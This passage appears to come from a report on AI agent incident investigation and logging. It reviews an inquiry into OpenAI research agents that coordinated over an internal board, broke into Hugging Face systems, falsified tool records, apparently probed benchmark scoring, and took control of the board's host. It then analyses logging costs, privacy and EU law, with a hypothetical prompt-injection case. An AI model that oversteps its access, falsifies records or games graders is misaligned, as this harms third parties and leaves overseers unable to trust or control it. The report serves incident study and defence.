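Agents chose their own names and followed no single format for addressing one another. By the end of 13 July, 19 of them had published keys for signing messages, but their valid signatures cover only 429 messages, well under 1% of the total. The investigators had to use the transcripts to work out who wrote the rest.

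The investigators matched messages to transcripts in two ways. An AI analyst could take a message and search every transcript for the action that posted it. A model also went through each transcript in sections and listed the most important messages that the agent had written or had read and reacted to. The investigators then paired writers with readers by matching identifiers in the messages written and read. This second method produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board held. Wijk and colleagues think the surplus came mainly from messages that agents tried and failed to post.

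Investigators could use these links to trace instructions back through several agents. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work from one coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents.

The model also rated how much each message had changed what its reader did, but it based these ratings on reading alone, without the removal test that would support them. The investigators could not run that test on most of the agents because about 95% of those in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted.

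### The check on 100 messages

To estimate what was missing, the investigators randomly selected 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files. For 93 messages, an AI analyst found the exact action that had posted each one. For six more it found the agent but not the action, and for one it found neither. The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its small categories is probably off by one.

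Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant board activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The sample is a little small for the first claim. Allowing for chance, finding 99 agents out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%, and finding 93 actions out of 100 is compatible with anything from about 86% to 97%.

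Most of the unmatched messages point to missing transcript segments. Some appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after their likely author's transcript ended. Two came from a single agent whose environment had been reset, which wiped the latest part of its transcript and memory. The agent later found these messages on the board and noted that it did not remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets wiped the records of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after reaching the board.

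OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the same internal service. Agents also exchanged some files elsewhere.

Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool records. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators cannot rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, yet the transcripts it gave the investigators contained altered outputs. Both could be true if the monitors read a different record, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators explain the difference. Hashing the transcripts would not have prevented these gaps and false entries.

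### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for a run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, it is hard to tell which of two agents discovered something first, or whether an agent acted before or after a message reached it.

Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They then spread the steps between two such moments evenly. If step 100 happened at 14:00 and step 120 at 14:10, the estimate for step 105 is:

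14:00 + (105 − 100)/(120 − 100) × 10 minutes = 14:02:30

The method assumes that every step takes equally long. If the agent spent nine of those ten minutes on step 101, the estimate for step 105 would be more than six minutes too early.

To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. But known times tend to occur in clusters, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to predict.

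OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. Compared with these, the investigators' timeline was right to within a few seconds for the ten actions where the agent had learned the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten whose times were estimated. This is reassuring, but 20 actions is a small sample for 1,300 transcripts, and the investigators still expect errors of hours where known times are rare. The timeline is good enough to show how the attack developed from day to day, but not to show which of two agents acted first if they were a minute apart.

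Both published accounts put an agent's discovery of exposed Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on 10 July, but they differ on how many it found. Wijk and colleagues report two working credentials, and OpenAI reports 14. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

### AI analysts and their errors

The three investigators spent six days on site over three visits and could read only a small part of the material themselves. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

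More computing did not give the investigators more time to read what the AI analysts wrote. The analyses ran to well over a thousand pages and were often hard to follow, with the main findings unmarked. The investigators ran twelve searches for particular behaviours across all the transcripts. For at least three of these searches, they had no time to take in much of the resulting analysis.

The investigators know of several mistakes in the analysis. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records. An analyst also described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review that case, and it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh.

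Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no human could have covered the material in six days.

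Anyone with the same copy of the board can repeat a program's count of its entries, but the figure of 700 attackers depends on which transcripts a model classified as showing an agent taking part.

### How two companies found that they had the same case

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the company's own investigation, including a log of more than 17,000 events. AI analysts reconstructed the timeline in hours, which the company says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence looked like an attack, so it used an open model on its own machines. The METR and Redwood team had similar trouble until OpenAI removed the filters for them.

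By then Hugging Face could describe much of what the attacker had done, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. According to OpenAI, its staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, and nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face. The connection came on 20 July, from three matches:

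- **Credentials.** Among files that the agents had kept in an account with an outside storage service, OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response.
- **A hostname.** The name of OpenAI's internal server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **An account.** So had the same outside storage account.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's recognition to the reply about the credentials. Matching credentials alone showed only a possible connection, since two attackers can obtain the same ones. The hostname led to one company, and the shared account made a coincidence much less likely. No common identifier linked the two sets of logs, so the match depended on both companies having kept the same few details and on one of them contacting the other.

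Hugging Face later extended its record by recovering about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside machine and comparing them with its own platform logs, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that most of those actions failed.

Despite these records, the accounts differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes an attempt to find or steal them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently related to such tests, which fits either explanation. The agents' written reasoning supports Wijk and colleagues' explanation, and it is more direct evidence of motive than the datasets are. But it is still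 the agents' own account, and AI analysts selected most of the passages the investigators read.

### The alert in June

OpenAI had an earlier chance to act on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation on the same benchmark and saw that agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

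On 4 July, heavy agent activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were posting messages again the next day. OpenAI writes that the significance of the earlier messages had not been apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

The monitoring produced an alert, and the responders correctly identified its source. The failure came afterwards, in deciding how serious it was and who needed to know. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards.

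### Who set the terms of the inquiry

OpenAI, which had a strong interest in the result, chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. It also supplied all the transcripts and the copy of the board, so the check on 100 messages compared two sets of records from the same company. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It allowed them to include 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100.

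The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI had handled the investigation. The date range also limited what the investigators could establish about the period they did study, because it excluded transcripts from 19 July, the day agents gained control of the system that held the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and the missing transcripts would have helped to show whether any agent had altered its entries by then. Wijk and colleagues consider a significant change unlikely but say they cannot exclude it.

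There is also evidence on the other side. The visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI twice invited the team back. After the second draft stated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI supplied the larger set. The investigators took no payment apart from the free credits. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

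METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

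## What logging costs

Analysing the Hugging Face transcripts cost about $300 in computing per transcript, even though OpenAI had already collected and stored them. Besides reading the log afterwards, a deployer has to plan for storage, delay while the agent works, and engineers' time to build and maintain the logging. For an agent that reads text, storage is often the smallest of these four, but it is the easiest to calculate in advance.

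### Storage

The space that a log of sources needs is a simple product:

storage = tasks per day × sources per task × bytes per source × days kept

Suppose a deployer runs 10,000 tasks a day, each task reads 40 sources, and the deployer keeps the records for 180 days, though the law may require a different period. That makes 10,000 × 40 × 180 = 72 million source records. The table is based on assumed sizes of 2 MB for a full page with its images and scripts, 20 KB for the extracted text, and 1 KB for metadata with hashes. Its prices are based on the single-region standard rate in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, which is $0.000027397 per gibibyte (1.07 GB) per hour, or about $0.02 per gibibyte per month. Rates vary by location.

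| What the deployer keeps | Assumed size per source | Total | Cost per month | Cost per task over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full page | 2 MB | 144 TB | $2,682 | 0.9 cents |
| Extracted text | 20 KB | 1.44 TB | $27 | 0.009 cents |
| Metadata and hashes | 1 KB | 72 GB | $1.34 | 0.0004 cents |

The monthly costs apply once the store holds 180 days of records. After that, the deployer deletes one day's records for each new day it adds.

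The 2 MB assumption is close to what HTTP Archive's *Page Weight* reports for July 2025. The median inner page (any page other than a site's home page) was 2 MB on desktop computers and 1.8 MB on phones. But total storage depends on the average page size, and some pages are far larger than the median. On desktop, one inner page in ten had at least 3.4 MB of images alone. Storing full pages would therefore probably take more than 144 TB.

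Most of those bytes never reach an agent that reads only text. The median home page had 22 KB of HTML, the file that contains the page's text and structure. Images, scripts and fonts made up most of the rest. If the agent's tool fetches only the HTML, the deployer can keep both that file and the extracted text in about 42 KB per source. This comes to 3 TB, or $56 a month, and would be enough to discover an extraction fault like the one in the grant case. HTTP Archive measures files as they travel over the network, usually compressed, so this estimate assumes that the deployer stores the HTML compressed too. Logs for agents that work from PDFs or screenshots need more space.

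The fees for writing many small files can exceed the price of storing them. Google Cloud charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes to standard storage. A deployer that saves 400,000 separate records a day pays $60 a month in write fees, more than twice what it pays to store the text. If it combines each task's 40 records into one file, the fees fall to $1.50 a month.

Cheaper storage classes have other charges. In Google Cloud's Coldline class, storing the full pages would cost $536 a month instead of $2,682, but reading them all once would add $2,682. AWS's *Amazon S3* lists classes for rarely used data that bill every file as at least 128 KB. If the deployer stored its 72 million metadata records there as separate files, it would pay for 9.2 TB instead of 72 GB. It can avoid this by combining records into larger files.

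### Saving the same text only once

A scaffold usually sends the model the whole context again at every step. If the log stores each of these prompts in full, it holds the early pages many times over. Take a run of 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the context. The prompts contain 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the next and 100,000 at the last, so the log stores:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 tokens

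If the log stores only what each step adds, it holds 50 × 2,000 = 100,000 tokens. At an assumed four bytes per token and 10,000 such runs a day for 180 days, the full prompts take up 18.4 TB and the additions 0.72 TB. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the storage needed for full prompts but only doubles it for additions.

If the scaffold removes or summarises older material, a log of additions is not enough to reproduce the context. The log has to record each removal and replacement in order. The scaffold can also save a 32-byte hash of the complete prompt at every step. An investigator who rebuilds a prompt from the log can then compare hashes to confirm that it matches what the model received.

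Different runs often read the same pages, and hashes help here too. The scaffold can use the hash of a document as its name in the store:

1. It computes the hash of the text it has received.
2. It looks for that hash in the store.
3. If the store does not have it, the scaffold saves the text under that name.
4. In either case, it writes the hash into the log of the run, with the address, the time and the other circumstances of the visit.

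If 500 applicants ask about the same grant and every run receives the same text of page A, the store needs one 20 KB copy instead of 500 copies totaling 10 MB. The log still has 500 entries, because each visit had its own time and conditions. The same method works for system prompts, which may be identical in thousands of runs.

Storing one copy of a page for all the runs that read it saves more space when agents often read the same text, which varies between deployers. It saves less on raw files, because their hashes match less often than those of extracted text. It also makes deletion harder, because when the deployer removes an old run, it can delete a page only if no other run still refers to that copy. The store also needs a backup, since one damaged file would affect every run that refers to it.

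### Delay during the run

Recent measurements suggest that recording adds little delay, but having a model analyse the record during the run can add seconds. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that records which programs an agent starts and which files they read, write or rename. The tool records this in the kernel, the core of the operating system, outside the agent's own software. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against a provenance graph and can use a model to judge them. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) tests ProvenanceGuard, which makes several model calls for each check.

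| System | Test | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Warden, recording only | 1,000 cycles of program and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| Agent-Sentry, checks without a model judge | Runs with two checked actions on average | Under 10 milliseconds per run |
| Agent-Sentry, judge called for 3.1% of actions | The same | 73 milliseconds per run |
| Agent-Sentry, judge called for every action | The same | 2.4 seconds per run |
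| ProvenanceGuard | 3.6 model calls per case on average | 2.9 to 7.5 seconds per case, depending on the model |

Cui and colleagues tested the tool on two physical machines, a 16-core AMD computer and a slower 8-core ARM computer, with two ways of storing its state. On the AMD machine the average slowdown was 0.2% or 1.1%, depending on the storage method, which is less than the normal variation between rounds. On the ARM machine it was 3.5% with both methods, or about 0.3 seconds on a workload that took 8.3 seconds. Processor time also rose by 0.6% to 3.7%. The workload was artificial and consisted entirely of operations the tool monitors, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down by a smaller percentage.

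These figures do not include the overhead of saving pages, because Agent-Warden stores no page text or prompts. It also does not monitor network connections. It is most useful when an agent runs code. In one test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what the agent software reports about itself, lost the trail at that point, while Agent-Warden reconstructed it in all 30 runs with each method on each machine. *AgentSight* (2025) uses the same kernel technique to also read the traffic between an agent and its model, and describes the technique's overhead as minimal.

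The delays in the lower rows of the table matter only if the deployer wants to stop a bad action before it happens. For a research answer, the deployer can have a model check the citations after the user receives the report. For agents that act, Agent-Sentry offers a compromise. It called the judge for 3.1% of actions, which reduced the average delay from 2.4 seconds to less than a tenth of a second. ProvenanceGuard's slowest time came from a small model on local hardware and its fastest from one of Google's lighter commercial models.

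Scaffolds can also save pages in the background while the model continues. But if the scaffold crashes before the save finishes, the log loses the page. A safer method is to record the address, time and hash before the model receives the text, and to upload the text in the background. After a crash, the log would at least show that a page is missing.

### Building and upkeep

Adding the recording code can be quick. With PROV-AGENT, a tool that calls GPT-4o needs little more than the marker and the recording layer that Souza and colleagues provide. But someone also has to maintain the systems that process and store the recorded data. Flowcept, the software behind PROV-AGENT, sends the data through a message system to a central service, which converts them to a common form and writes them to a database.

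Kernel recording works without changes to the agent's code, which helps when the agent writes and runs scripts that nobody has prepared for logging. It needs high-level privileges on the machine and a version of Linux that supports it. Cui and colleagues tested their tool only on version 6.8. The tool loses its labels on files when the machine restarts, and can lose them when memory runs short.

A log needs upkeep for as long as the agent is in use. Field names change, as OpenTelemetry's have, and a provider may reformat its search results. If nobody notices that a new format has left the snapshot field empty, the deployer will discover the gap during an investigation. Rebuilding a few runs from the log every week is a simple precaution.

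Engineering time soon costs more than storage. At an assumed $100 an hour, the $27 a month for storing extracted text would pay for 16 minutes of work, and the $2,682 for full pages would pay for about 27 hours. A complicated scheme that reduces the text from 1.44 TB to 0.5 TB would save about $17 a month, so it is worth building only if it takes almost no time to maintain. Storing additions instead of whole prompts is easier to justify because it saves much more and is fairly simple.

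### Reading the log

A deployer of this size records more than people can read. The experts who labelled the Who&When failures took about 27 minutes per failure. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 runs a day would take 4,500 hours of work daily. Reviewing one run would cost $45 at the same assumed wage, as much as storing the full pages of about 5,000 tasks for 180 days.

Models read logs faster than people do, but they make mistakes, so investigators have to check what they write. Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis costs far less than running additional evaluations of an agent. That is a good reason for evaluators to read the logs they already have. A deployer, however, may be weighing the cost of reading against the consequences of leaving most runs unread.

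This cost also depends on where the log is stored. At Google Cloud's rates for most destinations, downloading all 144 TB of full pages over the internet would cost about $14,900, more than storing them for five months. Downloading the 1.44 TB of extracted text would cost about $160. Investigators would do better to search the full pages in the cloud and download only the runs they need.

### Three ways to store less

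To compare ways of saving, suppose the grant applicant complains on 4 October, five months after the run. This time the cause was an instruction planted in the forum thread, page C. Whoever planted it has since deleted it, and no public archive has a copy. Twenty of the deployer's runs in May read the thread while the instruction was there.

**Sampling.** The deployer keeps full records for a random 1% of tasks and nothing for the rest. It has a 1% chance of still having the applicant's run, and a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of having at least one of the 20 affected runs. Errors that pass from one run to another are even harder to trace. If an answer in May depended on a note from November and the deployer samples each run separately, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it kept both runs.

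Sampling works much better for measuring common errors. A 1% sample gives 3,000 runs a month. If the agent misreads dates in 5% of them, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true rate. Sampling works badly for rare harmful acts, because nobody can find a run that the deployer has discarded.

A deployer might save the text only for risky tasks, such as those that involve payments or medical decisions, and save just metadata for the others. A question about a closing date would almost certainly get only metadata. The metadata would still show that the agent read page C, but not what the thread contained. A search for the thread's address would find the other 19 runs, so the deployer could warn those users.

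Sorting tasks in advance also misses harmless requests that lead to problems, such as the question about skin medicines that took an agent into restricted files on the Medicare portal. The scaffold can instead hold the full record until the run ends and keep it if something unusual happened, such as a series of refusals. This would have preserved the record of the portal run, but not that of the grant run, which looked normal throughout.

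**Replacing text with hashes after a time.** The deployer keeps all text for 30 days and then deletes everything except the metadata and hashes. An applicant who complains within a month gets a full investigation. By October, the deployer has only a hash of the thread, which is useless because no copy survives to compare it with. The hash of page A is more useful because the funder may have the old version in a backup.

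The table gives the monthly storage cost of each option at Google Cloud's standard rate. All the options include metadata for the tasks they cover.

| Option | Cost per month | What remains of page C in October |
|---|---|---|
| Text for a random 1% of tasks | $0.28 | Nothing, in 99 of 100 cases |
| Text for the riskiest 5%, metadata for all | $3 | Address, time and hash |
| Text for 30 days, metadata for 180 | $6 | Address, time and hash |
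| Text for 180 days | $28 | The text, with the instruction |
| Full pages for 180 days | $2,684 | The same, with images and layout |

Only the last two would let the deployer find the instruction. The three cheaper options cost $22 to $28 a month less than keeping all the text, which is very little for a service that handles 300,000 tasks a month. Large savings are possible only for full pages. A deployer that wants the images could keep full pages for 30 days and text for 180, at about $475 a month, and still have the evidence about page C in October.

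### Logging everything or logging little

The argument for logging everything is that nobody can tell in advance which runs will matter. A deployer can delete saved pages it doesn't need, but it cannot recover an unsaved page that has since changed. At these volumes, storing the text for every run costs less per month than an hour of an engineer's time. A full store also lets the deployer answer questions it didn't anticipate, such as which runs read page C, whereas a selective store keeps only what its designers expected to need when something went wrong.

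There are good arguments for logging little. Someone has to secure every stored page and be able to find and delete it, and many pages and prompts contain personal or confidential information. Storage can also be expensive at a large scale. At the same list price, storing the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is working through would cost about $930,000 a month, though a company of that size would probably pay less. And a record does not help if nobody acts on it, as with OpenAI's alert in June.

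If money is the only concern, the case for keeping the text of every run is stronger than the case for logging little, at least for a research agent at the volumes assumed here. The deployer can save people's time by having them read only a sample of runs, and keep the rest in case someone complains. The case for logging little is strongest for images, screenshots and repeated prompts, which take up most of the space, and for sensitive text, where the price of storage is not the main concern.

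## Privacy, retention and deletion

Text is so cheap to store that a deployer has little financial reason to delete a log, but the people whose information is in it may have better reasons to want it deleted.

### Whose information the log holds

Suppose the grant agent's two searches on 4 May were "early-career fellowship hearing loss gene therapy closing date" and "can fellowship transfer to new host university". Anyone who reads them learns what the applicant wants to work on and that she may be planning to leave her university. The queries don't contain her name, but the log links them to her account. She may not know what they reveal, because the agent wrote them, using her request and perhaps notes it had saved about her.

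Replacing her name with a number would not be enough to protect her identity. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

The log also holds information about people who have never used the agent. Someone in the forum thread may have complained about a named referee, and the university's notice may give an administrator's telephone number. The log also contains the deployer's confidential material, such as its system prompt and internal documents. If the deployer is the applicant's employer, the log records when she works, what she asks for help with and how often she has to ask again.

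Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many kinds of human activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Agents may be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a few deployers. A deployer or a government could abuse this concentration for surveillance.

The applicant's request, the queries, the saved notes and the account number can all reveal private information about her, but page A is public. In the invented investigation, the decisive evidence was the raw file of page A and the text extracted from it. A deployer can therefore strictly protect the user's part of the log and still keep the pages in a form that investigators can read.

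### What each protection hides

The table compares five protections, which a deployer can combine.

| Protection | What it hides | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before writing | Details that a filter recognises, such as names and card numbers | Whatever the filter removed, permanently |
| Pseudonyms | The user's identity, from readers without the list of names | Little, if the list survives |
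| Hashing with a secret key | The value of an identifier | The value itself, though she can test a known one |
| Encryption with split access | All encrypted text, from anyone with only part of the key | Time, and the freedom to search across runs |
| Short retention | Everything, once the period ends | Every run that nobody questioned in time |

Redaction suits material that no investigation should need, such as passwords. Redacting anything else is risky, because the filter removes information before anyone knows what went wrong and which evidence will matter. A filter that removes dates in case they are birthdays would delete both 13 June and 30 June from the grant log. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "person 1", loses less information than leaving a blank, because a reader can still follow who said what.

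A pseudonym is a code that replaces the user's name throughout the log, with the list of codes and names stored elsewhere. It lets an investigator connect the May run with the November run that saved the old deadline, without learning whose runs they are. But the logged text can still identify the user, as the text in AOL's logs did. A new code for every run would hide more, but the investigator could no longer use the code to connect the May and November runs.

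Encryption lets the deployer store everything and restrict who can read it. To split the log's encryption key k between the deployer and an outside trustee, a program picks a random string k₁ of the same length and computes k₂ = k ⊕ k₁, where ⊕ combines the two strings bit by bit. The deployer holds k₁ and the trustee holds k₂. Neither part alone gives any information about k, but combining them recovers it. If either party loses its part, the log becomes unreadable, so it is safer to split the key into three parts, any two of which can recover it.

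Some deployers already have this kind of split without having planned it. They store encrypted results from Anthropic's search tool, which only Anthropic can decrypt. As long as Anthropic keeps no copy of its own, neither party can read the results without the other.

The holders of the key also need rules for using it. Chan and colleagues distinguish the granularity of access from its quantity. Granularity concerns whether a reader sees only totals, records without identities, or identifiable records. Quantity concerns whether she can see all records, those that match an approved search, or a few she has named and justified. An investigator of the grant run would need the full record of 4 May. To find other answers affected by the extraction fault, she would need only a list of runs that used the same software version on a page with a table, and a program could produce that list without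 showing her anyone's questions.

Short retention protects people even against a dishonest deployer's successors and against thieves, because the records no longer exist. It needs an exception for incidents, usually called a hold, which stops the deletion of relevant records until an investigation ends. A hold works only if someone reports the problem before the records are deleted. It should also cover related runs, such as the one in November, and have an end date so that the records are not kept permanently.

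Some harms appear too slowly to detect if logs are kept only for a short time. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job candidates for years, where a bias may become visible only across many decisions. They conclude that logs may have to outlast the agents they describe.

### Why hashing a nine-digit number fails

If a deployer replaces a nine-digit identity number in a log with its hash, someone who has the log can still recover the number, even though it can't be computed directly from the hash. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, so a program can hash each one and compare the results with the log. A computer that makes 10 million guesses a second would finish in 100 seconds.

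A common improvement is a salt, a random value that the program adds to the number before hashing and stores beside the hash. Without salts, an attacker can identify every user in the log with one pass through the billion numbers. With a different salt for each of 10,000 users, the attacker needs a separate pass for each, which would take up to 10,000 × 100 seconds, or about 12 days on the same computer. Identifying any one user still takes at most 100 seconds.

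A secret key solves this problem. The deployer computes a keyed hash, t = HMAC(k, n), where n is the number, k is a random key and HMAC is a standard way of combining the two. Someone who has t but not k cannot test a guess at the number, because computing the hash requires the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to try. An investigator who knows the complainant's number can ask the key holder to compute t and then use it to find her runs. The key holder can still make the billion guesses, so the key should not be on the same system as the log.

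Hashed web addresses have the same weakness. Sharif's logging format records a hash of each tool's parameters, including the page's address. An attacker could take known addresses from a web archive, add the tool's usual settings and hash each combination until one matched, so the format gives the applicant less privacy than it appears to.

Keyed hashes make provenance harder to check. The funder can check a copy of page A from its backup against a plain hash in the log without the deployer's help, but if the hash were keyed, it would first need the key. Plain hashes are better for public pages, and keyed hashes are better for identifiers of people.

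### Deleting from a log that only grows

A hash chain exposes any later change to an entry, including a lawful deletion. If the deployer simply removes the applicant's request from the log of 4 May, an auditor can no longer recompute the chain, and the log looks tampered with.

A small change to the chain avoids this. The logger first hashes each entry with a random value r(i), and the chain uses only the result:

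d(i) = H(r(i), entry(i))

h(i) = H(h(i−1), d(i))

To delete an entry, the deployer erases entry(i) and r(i) but keeps d(i). The auditor can still compute h(i) from h(i−1) and d(i), so every later hash matches. Erasing r(i) prevents the guessing attack, because without it nobody can test whether the deleted entry was a particular sentence or number.

The deployer leaves a marker where the entry was, with the date of deletion, the reason and the person who approved it. The deployer should also record these facts in a new entry at the end of the log, because the chain does not protect a note added in the middle.

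Another method is to encrypt each user's entries with that user's key and build the chain over the encrypted text. To delete a user's data, the deployer destroys the key. This leaves the chain unchanged and also makes the data unreadable in backups and write-once storage, from which the deployer cannot remove individual entries.

Destroying the key may not fully delete the data. A copy of the key may survive in a backup, and the deployer cannot prove that none does. The encrypted text also remains, so a future weakness in the encryption could make it readable. The times and sizes of the entries may still show that she used the agent on 4 May. Destroying a key also may not satisfy a legal right to erasure. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority, CNIL, treated comparable methods as close to erasure but left open whether they were equivalent to it.

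If 500 runs share one stored copy of page A, the deployer cannot encrypt that copy with one applicant's key. It can instead use her key to encrypt her request, the queries and the links from her run to the pages, and encrypt the public pages with a general key. Destroying her key then removes the evidence that her run read page A but leaves the page available to the other runs.

Copies of her information may exist outside the entries under her key. The agent may have saved a note about her project, and a subagent may have repeated it in a report. A forward search along the derivation links would find these copies. Without those links, a deployer may confirm a deletion in good faith while several copies remain.

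A marker also doesn't show whether a deletion was proper or a cover-up. A deployer that found a fault in its own software could erase the record of the run and give "user request" as the reason. The chain would show that an entry once existed, but not what it contained. An outside party should therefore keep a copy of the user's signed request, and the deployer should not be able to delete entries under a hold without someone else's approval.

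### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants or deciding on access to public benefits. An agent that looks up closing dates would not normally be high-risk, but a similar agent normally would be if an employer used it to research and rank job candidates.

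Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help monitor it after it goes on the market, and let the deployer watch how it operates. The article does not list any fields for most systems. It does not require a web address, a snapshot or a link between a source and a claim.

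The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The reference database is the closest thing in Article 12 to a named source. A research agent that ranks candidates might arguably have to record its sources too, if its risks can't be monitored without them, but this would follow from the purpose of the log rather than the wording of Article 12.

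Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both articles cover only automatically generated logs under the organisation's control. Providers and deployers must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, so a company that builds a recruitment agent on another company's model can be the provider of that agent. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

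The phrase "under their control" in Article 26 leaves a gap for agents that depend on provider-run search. The article does not require deployers to keep the text of a page that the search company never gave them.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

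A technical standard could supply the details that Article 12 leaves out. In 2025, ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems, became a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment. Even when the standard is final, following it would give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the Act only if the European standards organisations adopt it and the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

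### What the GDPR limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any log that contains personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Under Article 5, the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose (data minimisation), and kept in a form that identifies people for no longer than necessary for that purpose. The regulation doesn't set a specific retention period, so the deployer has to choose one and be able to justify it.

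Under Article 17, the applicant can ask the deployer to erase her data, for instance when the deployer no longer needs it. Two of the exceptions matter for logs. The deployer may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law, and data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The first exception would cover logs that the AI Act requires. The second would probably cover the run of 4 May once the applicant has threatened to sue, but it would be hard to stretch it to every user's runs in case someone sues some day.

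The AI Act and the GDPR therefore conflict less than they appear to. For a high-risk system, the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping automatic logs, and the GDPR limits what else the deployer keeps and for how long. A deployer that stores full prompts for three years cannot justify this by citing a duty to keep event logs for at least six months. For an ordinary research agent, the AI Act provides no justification, so the deployer would usually have to argue that its interest in finding errors outweighs the users' interest in privacy. That argument is easier to make for 90 days of encrypted text than for ten years of readable text.

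Pseudonyms and encryption help with this argument, but they do not exempt the log from data protection law. The GDPR treats pseudonymised data as personal data when whoever holds it can link it back to a person.

The GDPR can also help an investigation. Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which would let the applicant obtain at least her own request and the answer without going to court. The right probably does not cover the text of page A, because that page contains nothing about her.

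### The chat logs in New York Times v. OpenAI

In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI for copying its articles to train models. Other news publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York is handling them together. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced or drew on their articles. Most of the people who wrote the prompts in those logs had nothing to do with the dispute.

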